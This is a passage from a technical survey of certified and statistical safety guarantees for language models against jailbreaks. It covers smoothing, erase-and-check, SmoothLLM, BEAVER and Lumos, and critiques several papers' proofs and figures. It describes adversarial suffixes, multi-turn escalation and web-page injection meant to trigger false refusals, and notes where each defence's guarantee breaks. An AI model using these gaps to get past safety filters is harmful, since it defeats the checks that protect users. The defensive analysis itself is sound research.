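Suppose that a text has 100 tokens. The system keeps 10 of them at random, hides the rest, and asks the model to classify what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the majority answer. An attacker now changes 5 tokens. If the kept set contains none of the 5, the model receives exactly the same input as before the attack and gives the same answer. The probability of this is

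> C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) = (90 · 89 · 88 · 87 · 86) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97 · 96) ≈ 0.584

In the other 41.6% of samples, the model sees at least one token that the attacker chose. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the model gave the right answer on all of these samples before the attack and gives it on none of them afterwards. If the right answer had a share p of the votes, it keeps at least p − 0.416. It therefore keeps its majority if p is above 0.916. For a text of N tokens with k kept and r changed, the general rule is

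> ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k), and the certificate holds if p > 3/2 − ρ

With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.001, about 943 must agree for the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p to be high enough to certify robustness to 5 changes.

Since p cannot exceed 1, ρ has to be above one half, however good the model is. A system that keeps 10 of 100 tokens can therefore certify at most 6 changes, because ρ is 0.522 for 6 and 0.467 for 7. A system that keeps 30 can certify only one change, and one that keeps half or more can certify none, since a single changed token then appears in at least half of the samples. A useful radius therefore requires a model that can recognise the right answer from a small fragment of the text.

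The system can also use a threshold lower than a majority. If it refuses whenever the model flags more than 5% of the copies as harmful, p only has to exceed 0.05 + 1 − ρ. When each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens, this certifies refusals against 20 changed tokens, provided that the model flags more than about 95.5% of the copies of the unaltered request. The drawback is that the system also refuses any harmless prompt if the model flags more than 5% of its copies.

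### From masked words to denoised prompts

These certificates began with text classifiers. According to Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, SAFER introduced them in 2020 by randomly replacing words with synonyms. RanMASK then hid random words instead, and Text-CRS extended the approach to inserted, deleted and reordered words. SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill in the hidden words before classification. The language model is not given the hidden words, so the deletion proof still applies to the two steps together, just as the proof for noisy images still applies when a denoiser cleans them up first.

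The simple proof does not always give the strongest guarantee that the vote supports. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) computes the exact worst case for a given vote by solving a knapsack problem, which finds the sampled texts that could have supplied the original votes while losing as many as possible after the attack. The paper applies this method to safety detectors, language models that label prompts as harmful or safe. It certifies an average of 2.02 changed tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o, smoothed by replacing random tokens with others. It certifies 6.41 tokens for one based on Llama-3-8B, but only if the attacker's changes stay within a padded region that stands for a suffix. Both guarantees cover the smoothed detector, not the model that answers the prompt.

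In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use GPT-3.5 as the classifier. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The system then makes 1,000 copies, replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms, groups the copies by meaning, and counts the votes in the largest group. With δ = 0.05, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. RanMASK, also run on shortened texts, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. In separate tests with Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the method correctly classified 91.0% of unaltered reviews and 84.3% of unaltered articles.

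These radii carry a weaker guarantee than they appear to. The deletion proof requires that a hidden word not affect the sample, but CluCERT replaces the word with something similar, so if an attacker has changed it, the replacement will resemble the attacker's version. The Clopper-Pearson bound also requires the votes to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and they no longer are once CluCERT discards copies after drawing them.

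The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, so a single change to the original could count as several if it leads the language model to keep different words. Finally, the bound multiplies 1 − ρ by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Using a γ below 1 means assuming that some samples with a changed word still give the same answer, which may be true for ordinary synonyms but is hard to guarantee for words an attacker picks. The radii are therefore better read as estimates than as worst-case certificates.

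### A deterministic certificate that rests on samples

Language models handle fragments badly because they are trained on complete texts. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, retrained Llama-3-8B to judge prompts from fragments. They hide tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, but always keep the system prompt and chat formatting, which they assume an attacker cannot change. When 70% of the tokens are kept, they report an average certified radius of about 14.6 tokens against one type of attack. They call the certificate deterministic.

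The certificate is probabilistic because each vote is estimated from 100,000 random samples with δ = 0.001. This is normal for a smoothing certificate, but the radius has a more serious problem.

Their theorem certifies an answer if its lead over the runner-up is greater than 1 − 2ρ. The last line of their proof gives a different condition, 2(1 − ρ), which for two classes is the same as the rule derived above. A simple case shows that the condition in the proof is the right one. Suppose the system keeps 70% of the tokens (ρ = 0.3), and the model refuses a request on every sample but complies whenever it sees one particular token. If an attacker puts that token into the prompt, it appears in 70% of samples, so the vote goes from unanimous refusal to 70% compliance. The theorem as stated would certify the refusal, because its lead is 1 and the condition requires a lead of only 0.4. The paper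 describes a model of this kind when it argues that the bound cannot be improved.

The table compares the median radii Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radii their proof allows, even with a unanimous vote. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
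| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Even if the theorem were correct, it would allow at most 7 changes with 100,000 unanimous votes and 70% of tokens kept, which is less than both the reported median of 8 and the reported average of 14.6. The paper defines accuracy on harmless inputs as the MMLU score, but gives it as 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for the same setting. The proof covers only replaced tokens, although the paper's attacker may also insert and delete them.

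Retraining on fragments is still sensible, because a valid certificate needs a model that can read them. According to the proof, a system that keeps 10% of the tokens could certify up to 6 changes, but at that setting the model scores 34.2% on an exam where guessing scores 25%.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, need no vote. Their procedure, erase-and-check, puts a safety filter in front of the language model. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it does the following:

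1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, and repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions the system checks is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system will reject the altered prompt, whatever the suffix contains. The share of harmful prompts with a certificate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. That accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task.

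This is the strongest valid certificate of the methods here, and it has no δ if the filter is deterministic, but it has all the filter's weaknesses. The 100% figure comes from 120 test prompts, which is enough to show with 99% confidence that the filter catches at least 96% of similar requests. The test prompts and the 400 training prompts come from the same collection, AdvBench, whose requests are short and blunt. A reworded harmful request counts as a new request, and the filter may miss it.

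A filter that flags every prompt would also get a certified accuracy of 100%, so accuracy on safe prompts matters just as much. With up to 20 tokens deleted, the system accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. However, those prompts average only about 15 tokens, so most had fewer than 20 tokens to delete.

The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the filter runs at most 21 times. For a 100-token prompt, it needs about 1,800 runs if the attacker may insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, and more than 5 × 10^20 if the 20 tokens may be scattered. Kumar and colleagues tested at most 6 scattered tokens, which took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt.

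Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes than voting because it rejects a prompt if even one of the shortened versions is flagged as harmful. Kumar and colleagues showed that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens. Rejecting a prompt after a single alarm makes sense if false alarms do little harm, but it ignores how a suffix changes the prompt's meaning. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check would reject that prompt too.

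The certificate is one-sided and does not stop an attacker from getting a safe prompt rejected. Kumar and colleagues argue that no user would want this. That is true of users' own prompts, but someone who can add text to a web page the model reads could block other people's requests this way.

### SmoothLLM and the fragile suffix

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) judges the model's replies, whereas a filter judges only the prompt. It makes N copies of the prompt, usually 20 or fewer, and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, a judge labels each reply as harmful or harmless, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

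SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes k-instability, meaning that an adversarial suffix stops working once k or more of its characters change. The attacked prompts in its Llama 2 experiments averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Randomly changing 10% of the characters alters 16, about 9 of them in the suffix. If k = 8, the attack fails on a single altered copy with probability of about 78%, and a majority vote over ten copies raises this to about 99%.

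The certificate's perturbation set depends on how the model responds to the attack, so the guarantee is not worst-case. A user cannot determine k from a prompt, and an attacker can search for a suffix that survives more changes. A smoothing certificate without the assumption would need far more copies. Even if all ten copies agree, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p is only 0.501 at 99.9% confidence, which is too low to certify against any change by the attacker.

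In practice, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated search for suffixes, to below 1%, and an attack designed against a simplified version of the system was no more successful. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that randomness can hinder the search for an attack without making the system robust. SmoothLLM also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

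Robey and colleagues also propose a variant that avoids most of this loss by returning the model's reply to the unaltered prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. The guarantee cannot carry over to this variant as they describe it. A fragile suffix fails on the altered copies, so the vote finds no jailbreak and the system returns the reply to the unaltered prompt, on which the attack works.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate did not drop to zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, the fitted curve levels off at 1.3% when the changed characters are scattered. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε if at least k characters of the suffix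 change. For this attack, they get k = 6 at ε = 0.05.

The weaker assumption is more realistic, but their data do not quite establish it. The certificate needs ε to hold for the particular suffix used in the attack, while the fitted curve averages over many prompts. An average success rate of 1.3% could mean that every suffix survives 1.3% of the random changes, in which case the vote stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that 1.3% of suffixes survive every change. The vote would stop none of those, and an attacker would look for them.

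### Disrupt, then rectify

Random changes turn a prompt into text unlike anything the model saw in training. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair each copy before the model answers it, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or summarising. If a language model does the repairs, ten copies take about twenty model calls, plus any calls for the judge. The guarantee covers the voting system and uses Hoeffding's inequality. Let a be the probability that the model refuses a single repaired copy. If

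> a ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

then the vote refuses with probability of at least 1 − ε. For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, a has to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the binomial formula shows that 0.70 is enough.

The larger problem is that a depends on the attack. The theorem shows that voting improves a defence that works on most copies, but it does not identify any set of prompts for which the defence does so. If an attack succeeds on most copies, voting makes the defence worse.

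Lin and colleagues try to close the gap by assuming that a grows at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that the system changes, at a rate they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only sets an upper limit on growth, so it does not guarantee that a grows at all. The theorem therefore does not certify robustness to even one changed word.

### Conversations

A user can also lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. If each turn stays safe with probability at least p, whatever the attacker does, then all k turns stay safe with probability at least p^k. For p = 0.95, this lower bound is about 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20.

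Liu and colleagues try to improve on this in two ways. They cluster conversations by meaning and bound the risk separately for staying in a cluster and for moving to another. They also define a "persistence" β, the smallest probability, over all safe conversation states and all allowed messages, that the next turn is safe and keeps most of the distance to an unsafe state. This gives a bound of β^k, which they say is better than p^k when β > p.

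But β can never be greater than p, because every outcome that counts towards β is safe and so also counts towards p. The values reported for Llama 2, β = 0.79 and p = 0.78, are possible only because these minimums were estimated by sampling. The 100 samples used per cluster cannot show the worst case over all states and messages.

Even at face value, the certified probabilities are low, although each message may differ from a reference message by only about five character edits. For GPT-4o, the reported lower bound on the probability that a conversation stays safe is 0.55 over 5 turns and 0.32 over 10. For Llama 2, the bound falls from 0.36 over 5 turns to 0.02 over 20. In simulated attacks that escalated gradually, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials. This is above the 0.55 bound but doesn't test it, because such attacks use new messages rather than small edits of a reference.

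### Certified sizes and the length of real attacks

The table lists the certified sizes as their papers report them, with corrections where the proofs allow less.

| Method | Model | Certified size | Performance without attack | Model calls | Guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | DistilBERT | suffix of 20 tokens | accepts 98% of safe prompts | up to 21 | separate filter |
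| Erase-and-check | Llama 2 | suffix of 20 tokens | accepts 97% of safe prompts | up to 21 | separate filter |
| SmoothLLM | Llama 2 | none without the assumption | PIQA falls from 76.7% to 70.3% | up to 20 | vote over replies |
| CluCERT | GPT-3.5 | 1.2 to 3.5 words, an estimate | 84% to 91%, with Vicuna-7B | 1,000, plus shortening | vote over shortened texts |
| Cheng and colleagues, 70% kept | Llama-3-8B | 8 tokens reported, 0 by the proof | MMLU 67.9% | 100,000 | vote over fragments |
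| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | about 5 characters per turn, an estimate | model unchanged | 100 per cluster, in advance | whole conversation |

Automated attacks often produce suffixes about 20 tokens long, and the harmful requests in AdvBench average 16 tokens. At these lengths, even a one-token random fragment of the attacked prompt comes from the suffix 56% of the time, so no majority vote over random fragments can certify the prompt. Longer requests are easier to certify. When an attacker changes 20 tokens of a 400-token request and each fragment keeps 10, a certificate is possible if the model recognises the request as harmful from more than about 90% of the fragments.

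Erase-and-check is the only method in the table with a valid certificate for 20 tokens, but the certificate holds only if the prompt still contains the original request word for word. Many attacks don't leave the request intact. Of the 34 jailbreak methods that Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, 23 write or rewrite the prompt as a whole, and only 8 work purely at the level of tokens. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that neither erase-and-check nor SmoothLLM guarantees anything against attacks outside the assumed form, and that the result then depends on what the undefended model does.

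## Bounding the probability of a harmful answer

A language model can give a harmful answer to an unaltered prompt, because it draws each token at random. Average-case certificates bound how often this happens, either over repeated answers to one prompt or over prompts drawn from a distribution.

### One prompt, many answers

The simplest approach is to send the model the same prompt many times, count the harmful answers and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval. Nazeri and colleagues did this with four prompts that asked for dangerous or criminal help, on two open-weight models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Each setting was limited to 1,000 tokens total, with at most 128 per answer.

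No answer was harmful in any setting. The 95% confidence upper bound on the harmful rate was 25% to 28% for Phi-4, which was tested on one of the prompts, and 4% to 12% for Llama, which was tested on the other three. A bound of 26% corresponds to 12 harmless answers, and the lowest bound, 3.8%, corresponds to 95.

The bounds are wide mainly because they are based on only 12 answers. Certifying a rate of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, all harmless. At the length of Phi-4's answers, that is roughly 250,000 tokens, a modest job for the data-centre GPU used in the experiments. The two-sided interval also wastes half of δ on a lower bound that is zero anyway. A one-sided bound from the same 12 answers would be 22%.

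In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of three words or phrases, and any answer that contained one of them counted as harmful.

### Searching the tree of possible answers

Counting answers ignores the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so anyone with access to these can compute it exactly. If a search finds some harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the harmful rate that holds with certainty, so it needs no δ.

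The possible answers form a tree in which every branch adds one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^640 answers of 128 tokens, so the search needs guidance. Nazeri and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, feed them to the model, and subtract the average internal activations of the harmless ones from those of the harmful ones. The result is a direction that tends to accompany harmful text.
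2. Score each unfinished answer by its probability and by how closely its activations match this direction.
3. Extend the answer with the highest score by its 10 or 20 likeliest next tokens.
4. If the judge flags the extended text, add its probability to the lower bound and stop extending it.

The last step requires that a harmful beginning stay harmful whatever follows, which holds when harm is defined by a list of forbidden words. The direction in the first step is a heuristic. If it is wrong, the search finds fewer harmful answers, which lowers the bound but leaves it valid.

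With the same 1,000 tokens, the search nearly always found harmful answers where sampling had found none. The positive lower bounds ranged from 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. They depended heavily on the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. For Phi-4, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the bound from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻¹⁴. In one experiment, the search found an unlikely token that was always among the model's top ten choices and led to a flagged answer whenever the model produced it.

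A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. If the harmful answers found so far have a total probability of 2%, the model breaks a limit of 1% whatever its other answers contain. If they total 10⁻⁶, the unsearched part of the tree could still hold enough harmful answers to break the limit, and a longer search can only raise the bound.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model cannot be certified as safe, but this follows only if the limit on the probability of a harmful answer is zero. No ordinary language model could meet that limit. The softmax function gives every token a positive probability, so every possible text has some chance of appearing unless the user restricts the choice of tokens. The experiments don't show whether the model meets a limit of 0.1%. Even in the most informative one, the harmful rate could be anywhere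 from about one in a million to 10%.

### Bounds from both sides

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also obtains an upper bound, by adding up the probability of harmless answers as well as harmful ones. At every point in the search, the model's probability is divided among finished answers that the judge has accepted, finished answers that it has rejected, and an undecided remainder. The harmful rate is at least the rejected share and at most the rejected share plus the undecided share.

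BEAVER always works on the undecided text with the highest probability. If the text is a finished answer, the judge labels it. Otherwise, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

In a toy example from the paper, a user asks for a list of files and the model replies with a shell command. The judge rejects any command that deletes files, changes permissions or reads the password file. After eight runs of the model, the search has found three harmless commands with probabilities of 30%, 18% and 10%, and one deletion command with 9%. The remaining 33% of the probability is undecided, so the probability of a harmful answer is between 9% and 42%. If the judge can reject commands that delete files or change permissions after seeing only their first word, the lower end rises to 17% and the search needs three fewer runs.

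The search stops when every undecided text has a probability below a chosen cut-off, which Wadhwa and colleagues call ε. This ε limits the probability of each undecided text, not the failure rate, and many unlikely texts can add up to a large undecided share. They prove that no search of this type can reach the cut-off in fewer runs, but this does not mean that taking the likeliest text first settles the most prompts. In one of their comparisons, a rule that favoured branches where it had already found violations settled 178 of 300 prompts instead of 157, with 30% more runs.

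The BEAVER experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks, with 300 prompts for each task. Each prompt combined a request with an adversarial system prompt. A system prompt gives the model instructions before the user's message, and these instructions told it to comply.

- In the email task, the model had to supply a person's address, and the judge looked for any of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company emails.
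- In the code task, the model continued a C or C++ program, and the judge was a set of rules for detecting insecure code.
- In the toxicity task, the model continued a sentence, and the judge was Detoxify, a classifier of toxic text.

The email answers had at most 16 tokens, and the others at most 32. BEAVER sorted the prompts by whether the harmful rate was above or below 10%. The paper calls a prompt "safe" if the rate is at most 10%, which is a generous use of the word. These are the toxicity results:

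| Model | Toxic rate, bounds averaged over prompts | Prompts above 10% | Prompts at or below 10% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% to 32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% to 97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% to 99.6% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% to 43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% to 98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

BEAVER also gave much tighter bounds than Nazeri and colleagues' search. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented that search and ran both methods with the same budget on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma-3-12B, the search showed that the probability of a harmful answer was above 10% for 20 of the toxicity prompts, while BEAVER showed this for 47.

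### When the search is better than counting

Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER showed up to 7.6 times as many prompts to have more than a 10% probability of a harmful answer as a sampling method did, with fewer runs. Unlike the Clopper-Pearson test, their sampling method adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it draws, so a repeated answer contributes nothing.

Sampling answers and counting the toxic ones would do far better with the same budget of 2,500 runs per prompt, at one run per token. If 66 sampled answers are all harmless, the rate is at most 10% with δ = 0.001, and at 32 tokens each these answers take 2,112 runs. Ten answers are often enough to show that the rate is above 10%. If six of them are toxic, it almost certainly is, since at a rate of exactly 10% this would happen less than twice in 10,000 attempts. BEAVER's main advantage on the toxicity task is therefore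 that its bounds have no failure probability δ.

The email task is different because a few short answers account for almost all the probability. For Qwen3-4B, 16 runs per prompt narrowed the gap between the bounds to 0.4 percentage points on average. If the model leaks an address half the time on a given prompt, sampling would take about 240,000 answers to give an interval that narrow.

Longer answers spread the probability over many wordings. On the code task, lowering the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 28 times as many runs for Qwen3-4B and narrowed the average gap only from 39 to 15 percentage points. If this pattern continued, narrowing the gap to one point would take tens of millions of runs per prompt.

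Refusals cause the same problem. In another experiment, two models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and BEAVER bounded the probability of a toxic answer after each sampled chain of reasoning. In 301 cases, one model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER could show that the probability of a toxic answer was at most 10% in only one of these cases, because the model can phrase a refusal in so many ways.

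The bounds also apply only to answers sampled at temperature 1 and no longer than the length limit. Computing them requires the model's token probabilities, so outsiders cannot compute them for a model they can reach only through a chat interface.

### From one prompt to many

To cover more than single prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts as a random sample and apply the Clopper-Pearson interval to the number that BEAVER places above 10%. For Gemma-3-12B on the toxicity task, this gives:

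> With 95% confidence, at least 90% of the prompts in this distribution have a toxic-answer rate above 10%.

The 10% is a probability over the model's random answers, and it has no sampling error because BEAVER computes it. The 90% is a probability over the random choice of prompt, and the 95% confidence applies only to that choice. The lower bounds for the toxicity task range from 14% of prompts for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B, and are at least 42% for every model on the email task.

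The intervals' upper ends are not upper bounds on the true share of harmful prompts, because undecided prompts count as below 10%. Counting them as above 10% gives a valid upper bound. For Qwen3-4B, 158 of the 300 toxicity prompts are above 10% or undecided, and the true share is between 14% and about 58%.

The distribution is artificial. For the toxicity task, it consists of 5,000 prompts, made by combining each of 50 requests with 100 adversarial system prompts. The certificate holds for these prompts but doesn't cover other requests.

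### Programs that draw prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such distributions. A Lumos program builds a random prompt, sends it to the model, and passes the answer to a judge. It repeats this a set number of times and computes an interval. The prompts come from a graph whose nodes hold pieces of text, and the language ensures that the draws are independent, as the statistics require.

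They show that Lumos can express certificates that Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and others had developed earlier as separate programs:

- To test for bias, the program draws a random set of jailbreak instructions and puts it in front of two prompts that differ only in the gender of the person described. The judge compares the two answers. With the 1,000 draws that the program specifies, a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is at most about 6 points wide.
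- To test medical knowledge, the program draws a small part of a database of diseases and their relations, and turns it into a long passage with a multiple-choice question. The judge checks whether the model picked the right option.
- To test conversations, the program draws a path through a graph of harmful questions in which similar questions are neighbours. The model answers each question in turn, and the trial fails if any answer is harmful.

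The conversation test treats a whole conversation as a single trial, so its bound does not weaken with every turn, as it does when a certificate multiplies the safety probabilities of separate turns. However, the certificate covers only random paths through this graph, and an attacker who adapts to the model's replies may elicit harmful answers much more often.

Chaudhary and colleagues also wrote a new test for two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A driving simulator renders a road scene, the program adds a yes-or-no question about it, and the judge compares the model's answer with the correct one. On whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL was correct, with 95% confidence, in 78% to 88% of clear scenes but only 3% to 10% of scenes in heavy rain.

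The paper gives the sample size as 200, but no number of correct answers out of 200 gives its reported 83.2% accuracy in clear weather. A count of 208 out of 250 would match both the percentage and the interval. The correct answer to this question was always "yes". In the failure the paper shows, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. Such answers look more like excessive caution, although the abstract describes them as unsafe. The braking test is more worrying, since LLaVA was correct in only 19% to 30% of clear scenes, and in one it overlooked a barrier right in front of the car.

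### Two intervals that disagree

Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with BEAVER to test for leaked email addresses. They drew 50 prompts for each of ten requests and used BEAVER to bound the probability of a leak for every prompt. The average lower and upper bounds were 24% and 48% for Qwen3-4B, and 10% and 61% for Llama 3.2 3B.

Much of the interval's width comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which can handle values between 0 and 1 as well as yes-or-no results. With 50 prompts, it adds about 21 percentage points to each side even if every prompt gives the same value. The 95% confidence applies to each request separately, so it does not automatically carry over to an average of ten requests.

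When they drew a single answer per prompt instead, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a leak was only 1% to 6% for both models. They explain that this measures the model only under its default way of choosing tokens. If both calculations are right, that must be the reason, because for any fixed way of choosing tokens, the average leak probability over prompts equals the chance that one answer to a random prompt leaks. The sampling settings therefore seem to have mattered more than the statistical method. A certificate computed at temperature 1 gives little information about the same model run at a lower temperature.

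### RoMA and the fitted curve

RoMA, the method that extrapolates from a normal curve, samples small random changes to the input. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) applied it to two versions of BERT with 110 million parameters that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Because these models only classify text, the judge just checks whether the answer stays correct, and the results don't cover harmful text.

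One study created up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 sentences by replacing words with similar ones. For each variant, it recorded the score of the class that had lost on the original sentence. It then fitted a normal curve to these scores, transforming them first where necessary. The share of the curve's area below one half is the estimated probability that the answer stays the same. This probability averaged 97.2% for one version and 96.6% for the other.

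The scores fitted a normal curve for only 82% and 75% of the sentences. The fit failed altogether with random typing errors instead of word changes. Single-letter errors are few enough to try them all, and the exact result for the better version was 94.6%, close to the 94.4% Levy and colleagues estimated from a sample of 500 sentences.

They also compared RoMA with an exact method on small networks and found differences of at most one percentage point. But all of these networks failed on at least 10% of inputs, and at such rates, counting failures in a few thousand trials is just as accurate. The comparison therefore does not test the curve on failures too rare to appear in the sample, where it would be useful. The paper gives no confidence interval for any of its estimates.

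### Filtering answers as the model writes them

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) changes how a model writes its answer and then bounds the risk of the result, whereas the methods so far measure a model as it is. A second model, called a guardrail, checks the text after each claim, roughly a sentence. If the guardrail finds the claim unsafe, the system deletes it and the model tries again. If the model gets stuck, the system disturbs its memory of the text so far to make it write something different.

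The method bounds the risk by running the whole system on a calibration set of prompts. The guardrail gives every answer a risk score between 0 and 1, and a formula turns the average score into an upper bound with confidence 1 − δ. For example, if 200 prompts had an average score of 5%, the bound at δ = 0.05 would be about 9%. The theorem as printed seems to bound the risk of an individual answer, but the proof concerns the average. An average risk of 10% could mean that one answer in ten is certainly harmful.

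The paper tests two Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with attack suffixes added. The measured risk stayed below the 10% target in every setting. The paper doesn't state δ or the number of calibration prompts, and it shows its measured bounds only in charts.

The same guardrail filters the answers and scores their risk, so a harmful answer that it misses passes the filter and also lowers the measured risk. The bound therefore applies to the guardrail's score. The suffixes were also designed to attack the model without the filter. An attacker who targets the guardrail would use prompts from a different distribution, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts can undermine the guarantee.

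Deleting and rewriting claims does not give the same distribution of answers as discarding every unsafe answer and keeping the rest, although they also claim that it does. Suppose a model starts with claim A or claim B, each half the time. The next claim is always safe after A but only 1% of the time after B. If one discards whole unsafe answers, about 99% of those that remain start with A. But the system deletes only the latest claim, so it keeps B and rewrites the next claim until the guardrail accepts it, and half of all answers still start with B. The risk bound still holds because it uses scores from the system's actual answers.

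| Work | Models | Sample or budget | Result at 95% confidence, unless stated | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues, counting | Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 tokens | harmful rate at most 4% to 28% | mostly lists of three words or phrases |
| Nazeri and colleagues, search | same | 1,000 tokens | harmful rate at least 0 to 10⁻⁶, no δ | same |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, one prompt | five models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | on average 19 runs (email) to 1,139 (code) | average gap of 0.4 to 4 points (email), 22 to 39 (toxicity), no δ | address list, code rules, Detoxify |
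| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | same | 300 prompts per task | intervals 6 to 12 points wide | same |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, driving | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B | 200 images stated | intervals 7 to 15 points wide | match with the correct answer |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, email | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B | 50 prompts per request | intervals 51 and 24 points wide on average | leaked addresses |
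| Levy and colleagues | two BERT classifiers | up to 1,000 variants per sentence | estimate only | correct label |
| Kang and colleagues | two Llama 3.1 models | not stated | average risk at most 10%, δ not stated | guardrail model |

### Estimates of rare behaviour

None of these methods can show that a model's rate of harmful answers is below, say, one in a million. For 95% confidence, sampling would take about three million answers per prompt, all of them harmless, and BEAVER would have to resolve nearly all of the model's probability. Some researchers estimate such rates instead, without a guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues mention several of these estimation methods, including one from 2026 by Rico Angell and colleagues that draws answers from unsafe versions of the model.

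This technique is called importance sampling. The unsafe version gives harmful answers often, so a small sample contains many. To correct for this, the tester weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment approaches the true probability.

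The estimate from a single experiment can still be badly wrong. Suppose the original model gives harmful answer A with probability one in a million and harmful answer B with probability one in a thousand. The unsafe version gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version will contain no B 99% of the time, and the estimate will then be about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the true rate. The tester cannot detect the error from such a sample, because the estimate looks stable however they divide the data.

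The tester can prevent this by drawing half of the answers from the original model, so that no answer gets a weight above 2. This makes a valid upper bound possible, but the bound can't be much lower than one computed from the original model's answers alone, because only those can be relied on to include answers that the unsafe version hardly ever produces.

Such a sample still gives a guaranteed lower bound on the harmful rate. As in the tree search, the bound is the sum of the original model's probabilities for all the distinct harmful answers found.

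## What a published bound must disclose

In an abstract, an importance-sampling estimate of a one-in-a-million failure rate looks the same as a proven upper bound of one in a million, but only the bound rules out a much higher rate. To tell such claims apart, a reader needs to know the model certified, the perturbation set, the sampling distribution, ε, δ, the number of trials n, whether the tester fixed n in advance, how abstentions were counted, what served as the oracle or judge, and the numerical precision. The meaning of a bound can depend on any of these.

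### The model, the alterations and the distribution

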